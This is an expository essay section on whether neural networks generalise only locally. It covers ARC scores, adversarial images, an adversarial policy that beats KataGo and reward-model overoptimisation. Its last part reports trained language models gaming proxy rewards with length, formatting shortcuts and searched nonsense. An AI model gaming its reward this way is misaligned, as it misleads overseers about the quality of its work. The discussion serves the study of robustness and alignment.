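For years the results seemed to favour Chollet's view of deep learning. On the second version, ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 scored only 3.0% in May 2025. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5%. The third version replaces the grids with interactive environments whose rules the solver must discover by acting. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, reported a best score of 0.50% when it released this version in March 2026. In September the best score using ARC Prize's standard software for comparing models was 62.7%.

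The low scores never proved that neural networks can generalise only locally, because a system can fail a puzzle for many reasons. Anyone who took them as proof now has to explain the high scores, which don't prove the opposite either.

A puzzle's rule can be new without being far from the training data. The rules combine a limited stock of ideas, such as symmetry, counting and moving objects. A developer can generate a million practice puzzles from the same stock, and a new puzzle may then have close neighbours among them in every respect relevant to the network. Chollet's definition accounts for this by including what the developers prepared the system for, but a score alone doesn't show how they prepared it.

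Systems that reason at length can also reach an unfamiliar answer through familiar steps. A model might propose a rule, test it on the example grids, and try another if it fails. Each step could resemble thousands in its training data even if the whole sequence is new. Networks that learn parity from intermediate results work in a similar way. Such a system isn't local in its inputs as a whole, although its individual steps may be local.

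In the studies of CLIP and of rare facts, researchers could separate these possibilities because they knew what was in the training data and could remove parts of it. For an equivalent test on ARC, researchers would train a leading model without any grid puzzles, or without any puzzles that involve symmetry, and check which scores fell.

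## Adversarial inputs and the failure of local smoothness

Trained networks often misclassify adversarial images with high confidence. These images are very close to images the networks classify correctly, which is where a local method should perform best.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took adversarial inputs as evidence that deep networks are unlike kernel machines. A network can generalise non-locally, giving the same label to photographs of an object from different angles even though they are far apart in pixels. They concluded that it doesn't generalise locally, in the immediate surroundings of each image, contrary to what people had assumed, and that the smoothness assumption behind many kernel methods therefore fails for these networks. Random noise strong enough to make handwritten digits almost unreadable still left about half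 of them correctly classified, while much smaller changes found by a search fooled the network every time.

Domingos cites adversarial examples as a sign that networks behave like kernel machines. Szegedy and colleagues read them as a sign of a difference between the two, which is nearly the opposite of the common-cause claim.

### Many small changes that add up

The simplest explanation needs only a weighted sum. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, which we can put on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a linear classifier's weights average 0.01 in size, and each input shifts by 1/255, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, in whichever direction raises the score. The score then rises by

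150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If this score is the gap between two logits, a classifier that gave "cat" a probability of 95% now gives "dog" about 95%. If the shifts had random directions instead, they would mostly cancel. With weights of equal size, the score would typically change by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less, which is why random noise does little harm.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs because they are too linear. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, shifting each input by ε can change the output by as much as εmn, which grows with n even when ε stays fixed. ReLU networks are linear within each region of the input space, and designers keep other networks close to linear because that makes them easier to train.

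Linearity would also explain why one altered image often fools several networks, including networks with different architectures or training sets. If they all learn roughly the same weights, they respond to roughly the same changes. Goodfellow and colleagues altered digits to fool a deep network, then gave the altered digits to a linear classifier. When both classifiers were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The researchers accept that linearity doesn't account for every shared mistake.

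A linear function is far from local because its output keeps changing at a constant rate however far the input moves in a given direction. On this account, the network fails because it responds this way. The same property makes a ReLU network very confident far from its training data.

### Radial-basis networks under attack

If excessive linearity makes classifiers vulnerable to adversarial inputs, a classifier built from local units should resist them. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a shallow radial-basis (RBF) network, in which each unit responds only near a particular point, as a Gaussian kernel does. They compared it with a linear classifier and a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions. The changes to the digits were fairly large, up to 0.25 per pixel, but people can still read such images.

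| Classifier | Error on altered digits | Average confidence when wrong | Pure noise images classified as a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (softmax regression) | 99.9% | 79.3% | 59.8% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% | 98.35% |
| Shallow RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% | 0% |

The local network still misclassified more than half of the altered digits, so locality doesn't prevent errors, but it made confident errors rare. The network's average confidence was 60.6% on ordinary test digits and 1.2% on its mistakes on the altered ones, so at most 12% of those mistakes can have had a confidence of 10% or more. Rejecting answers below 10% confidence would therefore have caught most of them, though this might not work against someone who searched specifically for confident mistakes.

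This is the most direct evidence on whether locality causes adversarial errors, and it counts against the common-cause claim. The local model handled the altered images better than the other two models. When it failed, its output moved towards "none of these", as a Gaussian kernel machine's does far from its training data.

The smoothness of a Gaussian kernel machine also has a limit. When an input moves a distance δ, the value of a kernel of width σ changes by at most 0.61δ/σ. Shifting all 150,528 pixel values by 1/255 moves the image a distance of 1.52, so with σ = 50, each kernel value changes by less than 0.02. For the output to move by 5.9, the absolute values of the machine's weights αᵢ would have to add up to at least 320. That total is large for a handful of training examples but not for thousands, and it falls in proportion to σ.

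Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deep networks from local units, but every version that could resist adversarial changes had a high error even on its training set. *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reports the same difficulty with another highly non-linear unit, and alters the gradients because ordinary gradient descent could not easily train it. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) had more success with local units in the last layer and an option to reject an input. Its networks resisted several kinds of attack with a small reduction in classification accuracy, and relatively few adversarial images transferred between them and ordinary convolutional networks.

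A network with local units in its last layer is local in its features but not in its pixels. The earlier layers can turn an invisible change to the image into a large change in the features, and a Gaussian unit then responds to the altered image as it would to a distant one. *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014) makes this point about support vector machines that take a network's features as input.

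### Fragile features that predict the label

The linear account explains how small changes can add up, but not why training produces weights that respond to them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) proposes that these weights help classify the training data. It defines a feature as any function f of the image x, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero when an adversary can change each image slightly. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier learns any useful feature, robust or not.

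To test this, Ilyas and colleagues changed each CIFAR-10 photograph slightly so that a trained network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled the photograph with that class. A photograph that clearly showed a cat might now be labelled "ship". They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels. The new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally and 10% for guessing.

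A nearest-neighbour classifier based on pixel distance would have scored about 10%, because the new labels were random and the changes were too small to alter which photographs were close to each other. The network must have learned from patterns that people can barely see and that also occur in natural photographs of ships. In a harder version, every image of one class received the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still scored 43.7%.

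Suppose cats and dogs differ in two independent measurements, a and b. Measurement a averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Measurement b averages +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The most accurate classifier uses the score 4a + 250b, with positive scores classified as cats and negative scores as dogs. A typical cat scores 4 + 25 = 29. Lowering b by 0.12 reduces the score to −1, so the classifier labels the cat a dog. This change is small compared with the distance of about 2 between the class averages, but it is six standard deviations of b.

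Distance in the common-cause claim could also be measured in standard deviations, which would put the altered cat far from every typical cat and dog. Even so, a shortage of examples near the altered cat doesn't cause the mistake, because the classifier's rule is the best possible one for the training distribution and would stay the same with infinitely many examples. Ilyas and colleagues prove for Gaussian data that vulnerability arises from a mismatch between the distance implied by the data and the distance that limits the adversary.

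Fragile features explain many adversarial images, especially those that fool several networks, but not all. Gabriel Goh found that a little of the visible content leaks into the relabelled images, which accounts for some of the accuracy. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) finds that the features help little when a network trains without labels, and questions whether they are useful in general. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite adversarial examples by Preetum Nakkiran that don't rely on fragile features, and a new network can't learn to classify from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots specific to one set of weights.

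### Directions in which the data don't vary

*A Kernelized Manifold Mapping to Diminish the Effect of Adversarial* (Taghanaki, 2019) lists, besides the linear hypothesis, the hypothesis that adversarial images lie off the manifold of natural images. Gradient descent is a plausible reason why classifiers fail there. For a linear model, each step changes the weights by a multiple of a training input. If the training inputs vary in only 50 of 3,072 directions, the weights for the other 3,022 keep their random starting values. If those values are about 0.1 in size, the vector they form has length 0.1 × √3,022 ≈ 5.5, so changing an input by 0.2 in the worst of these directions changes the output by about 1.1.

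This explanation is the most favourable to the common-cause claim, because under it the network fails for lack of data in some direction, as it does when every camel in the training set stands in a desert. But the explanation doesn't involve a kernel that falls with distance, and the failure can begin right next to the training data.

Adversarial inputs can lie on the data manifold. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues trained networks to tell which of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, a point was on. One network trained on a million points made no errors on 10 million random test points, but a search found points exactly on the spheres that it misclassified.

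This network learned an ellipsoidal boundary and classifies a point z by whether Σ aᵢzᵢ² is above 1. It classifies every point on both spheres correctly only if each aᵢ lies between 0.59 and 1. Suppose there are 500 dimensions, and half of the coefficients are 1.2 and half are 0.5, so all of them are outside this range. At a random point on the inner sphere, the errors average out to give a sum of about 0.85, and the chance that the sum exceeds 1 is less than one in a billion. But moving such a point 0.22 along the sphere, towards the axes with the larger coefficients, is enough to bring the sum to 1. That distance is less than the gap of 0.3 between the spheres.

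In this case the training points came from the whole of both spheres, the correct boundary was simple, and the classifier was a single, nonlocal quadratic formula. It still had adversarial errors, because classifying random points correctly only requires the coefficients to be right on average.

### Vulnerability near the kernel regime

A network can also be vulnerable simply because its weights stay close to their random starting values. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, study two-layer ReLU networks in which each unit's weights move by at most a constant divided by √m, where m is the width. In this regime, a wide network behaves as a kernel machine.

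A linear function with d random weights shows why such networks are fragile. At an input of length 1, its output is typically around 1 in size, but its slope has a length of about √d, so a step of about 1/√d can bring the output to zero. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 values, that step is 1.8% of the image's length. Wang and colleagues show that ReLU units hardly change this, because the slope stays nearly constant over so short a step, and that the small weight changes during training also have little effect. They prove that, with high probability over the starting weights, an adversary restricted to steps of roughly this size can cause errors on at least 90% of inputs.

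The result holds for every network in the regime, regardless of its training method or data, so a lack of nearby examples can't be the cause of the vulnerability. The NTK of a ReLU network isn't local, so the result also doesn't show that local kernels are vulnerable.

The theorem requires a width of at least d^2.4 and at most a constant times exp(d^0.24), where d is the input dimension. If that constant is 1, no width meets both conditions when d is below about three million, so the proof may not cover ordinary photographs. But experiments on real images gave similar results, with accuracy dropping sharply for changes of around 1/√d. Accuracy under attack improved when the weights could move further from their starting values, which suggests that leaving the kernel regime helps, though it isn't enough by itself.

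### A smooth classifier exists in principle

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether images of different classes, such as cats and dogs, are too close together for any classifier to be both accurate and smooth. They measured the smallest distance between training images with different labels, where distance is the largest difference in any one pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1.

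| Dataset | Usual limit on adversarial change | Smallest distance between classes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 7 |
| House numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

The figures leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. A ratio above 2 means that no image can be a slightly altered cat and a slightly altered dog at once. If the classes are at least 2r apart, the function

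f(x) = (distance to nearest dog − distance to nearest cat) / 2r

is at least 1 for every cat and at most −1 for every dog. Moving an image by less than r changes each distance by less than r, so it changes f by less than 1 and can't change its sign. This classifier is smooth and right on every image, so accuracy and robustness don't inherently conflict on these datasets.

However, "nearest cat" here means the nearest of all possible cats, including those outside the training set. The measurements show that a new cat is some distance from every training dog, but they don't show that it is closer to a training cat. If the formula uses only the training examples, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which often misclassifies ordinary photographs. So a suitable smooth function exists, but a learner still has to find it.

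### The cost in examples and parameters

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, prove that learning a classifier that is robust to adversarial inputs can take many more examples than learning one that is accurate on ordinary inputs. In their main model, each of the two classes is a Gaussian cloud of points, and the clouds' centres are equally far from the origin in opposite directions.

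Suppose an example consists of 10,000 measurements, each averaging +1 or −1 depending on the class, with a noise standard deviation of 5. A learner that sees one example can use its measurements as weights and score a new example by the weighted sum of its measurements. If the new example belongs to the same class, the score averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is wrong less than 0.01% of the time. But most of each weight is noise, and an adversary who can shift every measurement by 0.5 can lower the score by about 20,300, which almost always flips the answer. Averaging ten examples makes the weights less noisy, so the adversary can lower the score by only about 7,500, and the error under attack falls below 1%.

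In general, robustness requires on the order of ε²√d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, while ordinary accuracy requires only one. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can achieve robustness with fewer, so the limit applies to kernel machines and neural networks alike. The number required depends on the data, though. In a second model, where each measurement is exactly +1 or −1, rounding each measurement to the nearer value undoes the adversary's changes, so robustness needs no more examples than accuracy. Handwritten digits, whose pixels are mostly black or white, are closer to this case.

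The extra examples may not all need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the error under attack into ordinary mistakes and changes in the classifier's answer when the input changes slightly. Measuring the second kind of error doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a learner can reduce it using unlabelled images.

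Smoothness also takes parameters. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Bubeck and Sellke consider models with p parameters that fit n noisy labels on d-dimensional inputs more closely than the noise should allow. For a broad class of data distributions and models, they prove that the steepest slope L satisfies, up to constants and logarithms,

L ≥ √(nd/p)

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. With 50,000 parameters, roughly enough to fit the labels, the lower bound on the slope is 55. With 1.5 million it is 10, and with 154 million it is 1. Photographs don't fill all 3,072 dimensions, so the true requirement is probably lower. Because the law gives only a lower bound on the slope, a network with enough parameters can still be far from smooth. A Gaussian kernel machine stores n training inputs of d numbers each, so it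 has about nd parameters, and the law doesn't prevent it from being smooth.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) prove in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that a ReLU network of moderate size can fit the training set robustly, but that robustness on new inputs can require a number of parameters that grows exponentially with the input dimension d, even when the classes are well separated. If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, the number can still grow exponentially with k. The curse of dimensionality here applies to the size of the network instead of the number of training examples. The result concerns the worst case, so we can't infer from it how large a network has to be for photographs.

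*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reaches a similar view from experiments and emphasises the amount of training data. It uses networks whose class scores can never change by more than the input does. If such a network gives the right class a lead of more than 2ε, no change of length ε can overturn it, so robustness is guaranteed rather than only tested against known attacks. The study finds that robust classifiers are possible, but that it is hard to learn ones that also work on new images.

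### Adversarial training

The usual defence is adversarial training. Each step searches for the change to each training example, within a fixed limit, that most increases the loss, then uses gradient descent to adjust the weights and reduce the loss on the altered example. In effect, this imposes a smoothness prior over a chosen distance, making the network treat nearby inputs more alike. It would be an odd remedy if adversarial errors came from relying too much on nearby examples.

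An early version of adversarial training, tried by Goodfellow and colleagues, cut error on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Progress on photographs has been slow. In 2018 the best published accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack was 47%. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% against a standard set of attacks, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, while ordinary accuracy on the same dataset was close to 100%. *MeanSparse* (2024) raised accuracy under attack to about 75% by filtering small variations out of a trained network's features.

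Bartoldson and colleagues also measured how accuracy under attack depends on network size and on the amount and quality of training data, much of it synthetic. Their curves level off at about 90%, and approaching that would take an impractical amount of computing. After showing people the images that had fooled their best network, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the changes had altered what the image showed. The realistic gap is therefore perhaps 15 percentage points rather than 25, which is still large for changes this small.

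Yang and colleagues found that networks trained in this way do much better on their training images than on new ones. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed this gap for two of the methods. Since the networks can fit the training set smoothly, the remaining difficulty is largely in generalising to new images, which is consistent with the results about extra data.

The protection is also specific to the kinds of change used in training. Taghanaki cites studies in which networks trained against changes limited at each pixel remained highly vulnerable to changes measured in other ways. Yang (2022), in *A Principled Approach to Trustworthy Machine Learning*, found that robust networks can keep the same answer over a long distance towards natural OOD images, such as a digit missing from the training set, but are still fooled by an adversarial image that is much closer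 in a worse direction. Distance from the training data therefore ranks the two images in the wrong order.

### Human vision and larger models

Some researchers attribute adversarial errors to networks relying too much on fine texture, whereas people rely more on shape. One way to measure the difference is to show images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and count how often the answer follows the shape. People choose the shape about 96% of the time. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani et al., 2023) reports 87% for its largest network, far above earlier networks.

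Sceptics question whether greater size makes a network classify images more as people do, because the architecture and training data also differed from those of earlier networks, and researchers were deliberately trying to reduce the texture bias. A network can also match people on these images without making the same mistakes as they do elsewhere. Even those who expect larger networks to become more human-like accept that adversarial images will still exist for them, though these images may look less strange to us.

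Another objection is that many real categories have no smooth boundary to learn. This may be true of business plans, since a tiny change to a plan can decide whether the business succeeds, and perhaps a classifier should be sensitive to such changes. For photographs, the distances Yang and colleagues measured are evidence against this objection.

### Superhuman Go programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, describes an opponent trained to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could beat it. Go should be a favourable case for robustness, because it has exact rules and programs that play far better than any human, and no change is invisible when every move puts a whole stone on the board. The opponent won mainly by steering the game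 towards positions in which KataGo's stones form a large loop, where KataGo fails to detect the threat to the loop until too late. Human experts could learn the strategy and use it without a computer.

The program gets its training data by playing against itself, and these positions seldom arise in those games. They are therefore rare in that data as well as adversarial, so if locality is the cause, extra training on them should help only with those positions and close variants.

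Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), including training on hand-made examples of the loop positions and training over several rounds against new opponents. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three, mostly with other versions of the same loop. So training on examples of the weakness didn't teach the programs a general rule for judging loops, much as locality would predict.

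The third defence tested a different kind of locality, that of the network's architecture. KataGo is a convolutional network with small filters, so it needs many layers to follow a loop around the board, which might have made it vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues replaced it with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly, but the transformer was also vulnerable to the loops.

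## Reward models under optimisation

The opponent that beat KataGo learned to win by searching for the program's mistakes. Developers who train a chatbot against a reward model unintentionally start a similar search, because any response the reward model overrates earns the chatbot a higher score. This tests the common-cause claim, because if the reward model is local, the search shouldn't lead far from the training data.

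### Training on comparisons

A reward model gives each response y to a prompt a score r(y). Training usually assumes that a person who compares two responses prefers y₊ to y₋ with probability σ(r₊ − r₋), where r₊ and r₋ are their scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. The loss on one comparison is

−log σ(r₊ − r₋)

If the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other, the model gives the person's choice a probability of 88%, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13. Adding 100 to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, so the comparisons determine only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt.

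Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual setup, in which reinforcement learning adjusts the policy, the same language model that wrote the compared responses. The reward model normally stays fixed throughout.

### A linear score on fixed features

A simplified reward model shows how comparisons relate to kernels. Suppose its last hidden layer turns each response into a list of features h, its score is the weighted sum r = ⟨u, h⟩, and training changes only the weights u. Let p = σ(r₊ − r₋) be the probability that the model gives to the person's choice. The slope of the loss with respect to u is −(1 − p)(h₊ − h₋), so a gradient step of size η adds η(1 − p)(h₊ − h₋) to u. The score of any other response, with features h', then changes by

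η(1 − p)⟨h₊ − h₋, h'⟩

After many steps, the new response's score is its starting score plus a weighted sum of terms ⟨h₊, h'⟩ − ⟨h₋, h'⟩, one for each comparison. This is a kernel machine whose kernel, the linear kernel on h, is fixed but not local.

For example, h might have three entries: accuracy from 0 to 1, length in hundreds of words, and the share of the text in Welsh. The preferred response is (0.9, 2, 0) and the rejected one is (0.6, 1, 0). If u starts at (0, 0, 0.3), both score 0, so p is 0.5, and a step with η = 1 changes u to (0.15, 0.5, 0.3). A fully accurate 100-word answer in English now scores 0.65, while a fully inaccurate 2,000-word one scores 10. The comparison only showed that someone preferred a 200-word response to a 100-word one, but the score keeps rising linearly with length, much as a ReLU network's output does outside its training range.

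The weight for Welsh is wrong for another reason. The two responses didn't differ in their share of Welsh, so the weight kept its arbitrary starting value. It would keep that value even after a million comparisons between pairs of Welsh answers, because the Welsh entries would cancel in every pair. The reward model would then have many training examples near any Welsh answer but still have an arbitrary preference for or against the language.

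Training usually changes h as well. The full parameter gradients then replace the features, so the kernel becomes the tangent kernel, which changes during training and has ⟨h₊ − h₋, h'⟩ as only one part. The network might learn to represent very long answers differently from fairly long ones. Many language models also normalise h before the last layer, which limits how high the score can go. The linear model therefore illustrates what can go wrong but doesn't predict how a real reward model scores a 2,000-word answer.

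### How optimisation changes the inputs

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, so training itself gradually moves the policy away from the kind of response that people compared. Ackermann and colleagues point out that more comparisons from the initial policy can't fully correct for this distribution shift. If the reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, fitting it to those comparisons finds the best compromise for the initial policy's responses, which is generally not the best one for the later policy's.

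Selection also causes trouble before the policy has moved at all. Suppose each response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 1,000 responses scores about 4.6 above average, but half of that is error, so its quality is only 2.3 above average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. For each extra point of score, expected quality rises by

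Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Under this rule quality never falls, however hard the selection. It just rises more slowly than the score.

Quality can fall if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose one response in 10,000 also gets a 20-point bonus unrelated to its quality. The best-scoring of 100 responses has an average quality of 1.8, and the best-scoring of 1,000 averages 2.1. With 10,000 responses, the average drops to 1.1, because the set now usually contains a response with the bonus, which scores highest even if its quality is ordinary.

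This reward model would do very well on an ordinary test, since it makes a large error on only one in 10,000 responses. But a policy free to maximise the score would write only responses with the bonus. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) makes the general point that low training error doesn't guarantee low regret, where regret is the true reward a policy loses compared with the best possible policy.

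### The gold-model experiment

Measuring overoptimisation requires many judgements of quality, which are expensive to get from people. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion weights and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. In each pair of responses, they labelled the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy's score and the gold reward.

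They did this by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n, which draws n responses from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the result had moved from the initial policy. This is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the responses y that the optimised policy writes, where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities of y under the optimised and initial policies.

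For best-of-n, the KL divergence has an exact formula. Rank all possible responses by proxy score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The winner's rank is below q only if all n candidates rank below q, which has probability qⁿ. A response at rank q is therefore nq^(n−1) times as likely to be the output as before. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winners gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

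With d = √KL, the gold reward fitted these curves, where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The first curve peaks at d = α/2β, where R is α²/4β. The second peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), though it can't be right very near the start, where its slope is infinite. Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, which are made-up values:

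| n | KL | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 responses takes about 400 times as much compute as choosing from 147 and gives a worse result, despite a higher proxy score. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it later predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

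One test question asked what is full of holes but still holds water. With a proxy of 12 million weights, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Single questions don't follow the smooth average curve, and the gold model evidently makes mistakes too. The experiment leaves out this second source of error, the difference between what the labels reward and what people want.

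Larger proxies overoptimised less. Their gold reward peaked higher, and β fell smoothly as the number of weights grew. More comparisons also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons gave much better results, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, presumably because it started better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL as a smaller policy's.

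### Growth with the number of comparisons

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the highest gold reward reached by best-of-n grew roughly as √log M as the number of comparisons M increased from 600 to 300,000. Their gold model had 70 billion weights, and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, √log M fitted with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for log M and 0.803 for √M. Because the first two fits are so close, the square root is less certain than the slow growth.

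Their theory assumes that each possible response has its own gold reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A comparison then reveals nothing about any response outside the pair, which is about as local as learning can be. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and a fraction p of these are suitable answers to a given prompt. The policy can do no better than pick the best of them, and the best of N normal draws is at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above average. If the KL divergence is also limited to K, the gain in gold reward is at most

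s√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

With p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. The formula also suggests how far developers should let the policy move, since K needs to grow only as fast as log M. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of KL.

The slow growth fits locality, but the experiment contradicts the assumption behind the formula. Aouad and colleagues tested the proxies on 128 prompts that weren't in the training set, so neither people nor models had compared any of the responses to them. If comparisons gave no information about other responses, the proxies would have been useless on these prompts. Their success is consistent with the theory only if different prompts share suitable answers.

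### Optimisation without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and related methods train the policy directly on the comparisons. DPO scores a response by a multiple of log(π(y)/π₀(y)), so the policy is its own implicit reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences replace the gold reward. Overoptimisation can therefore occur without a frozen proxy. Smaller models extrapolated more strongly from length, but correcting for length didn't remove overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

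An implicit reward model can also be more sensitive to wording. Take answers of a single word, and suppose that the policy scores each word v by ⟨w_v, h⟩, where h now represents the prompt and stays fixed. If people prefer "yes" to "no", then

log π(yes) − log π(no) = ⟨w_yes − w_no, h⟩

and a gradient step changes only the weights for those two words. The model's ranking of "certainly" against "never" stays exactly as it was. An explicit reward model reads the answer as well as the prompt, so if its features for "certainly" resemble those for "yes", the score of "certainly" rises too. Razin et al. (2025) argue that implicit reward models generalise worse for a reason of this kind. When h also trains, some of the lesson can carry over to other words.

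The implicit model here is more local than the explicit model in the earlier example, because each comparison affects only the words it contains. It generalises too little and so fails on rewording, whereas the explicit model generalised too far and failed on long answers.

### Shortcuts that work on every prompt

The same rise and fall appears with newer kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on medical and scientific questions using rubrics, lists of criteria for a good answer. A weaker language model judged each response against its rubric to produce the training reward. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions.

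On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score for a policy with 8 billion weights peaked at 31.2% near step 240. It then fell while the training judge's score rose to 72%, widening the gap between them from 29 to 44 percentage points. On the scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46%. Neither judge was trained on human comparisons for this purpose, and the stronger judge isn't always right. But if it were only too strict by a fixed amount, that couldn't explain why its score fell while the training judge's rose.

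Yang and colleagues suggest that the policy learned shortcuts for criteria that recur across prompts. For example, a bulleted summary at the top can satisfy "well-organized" regardless of the answer's content, so it works even on questions that are otherwise unrelated. A nearest-neighbour judge might overrate an answer because it resembled a good one, but the same trick wouldn't necessarily work on an unrelated question.

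The remedy that gives the paper its name drops a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step, so no single criterion counts every time. Over the last third of training, the version that dropped 50% averaged 57.4% on the scientific questions according to the stronger judge, compared with 50.4% without dropout. The difference was smaller on the medical questions, at 30.1% against 28.2%. With dropout, scores still fell from their peaks, but less steeply.

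### Is distance from the comparisons the cause?

Gao and colleagues expect that failures on out-of-distribution responses explain most of the fall in gold reward. Their example is a proxy that learns from ordinary answers that longer is better, then keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. This explanation is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it separately.

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, report that a top-ranked reward model gave random token strings an average score of −3.4 and good answers +17.5. It scored nonsense found by search as high as +43.8. Both kinds of nonsense are very unlike the answers people compare to train reward models. A local kernel machine would give both the same constant score far from its training examples, so distance alone can't explain the 47-point difference between them.

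Because the linear model's score depends on the direction of h, it can give most unfamiliar responses unremarkable scores and a few enormous ones. If h has 4,096 entries, a random vector of length 1 typically has a component of only about 1/64 along u. A search can find a vector of the same length that points almost entirely along u and scores about 64 times as high. Optimisation finds the few responses with enormous scores, so an average over random OOD inputs is a poor guide to how a reward model will perform under optimisation.

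Locality doesn't easily explain why the successful nonsense scored two and a half times as much as the good answers did on average. The nonsense may lie close to good answers in the model's features, as adversarial images may lie close to images of another class. That could explain a good score, but a much better one is harder to explain because a nearest-neighbour average can't exceed the highest score among the neighbours.

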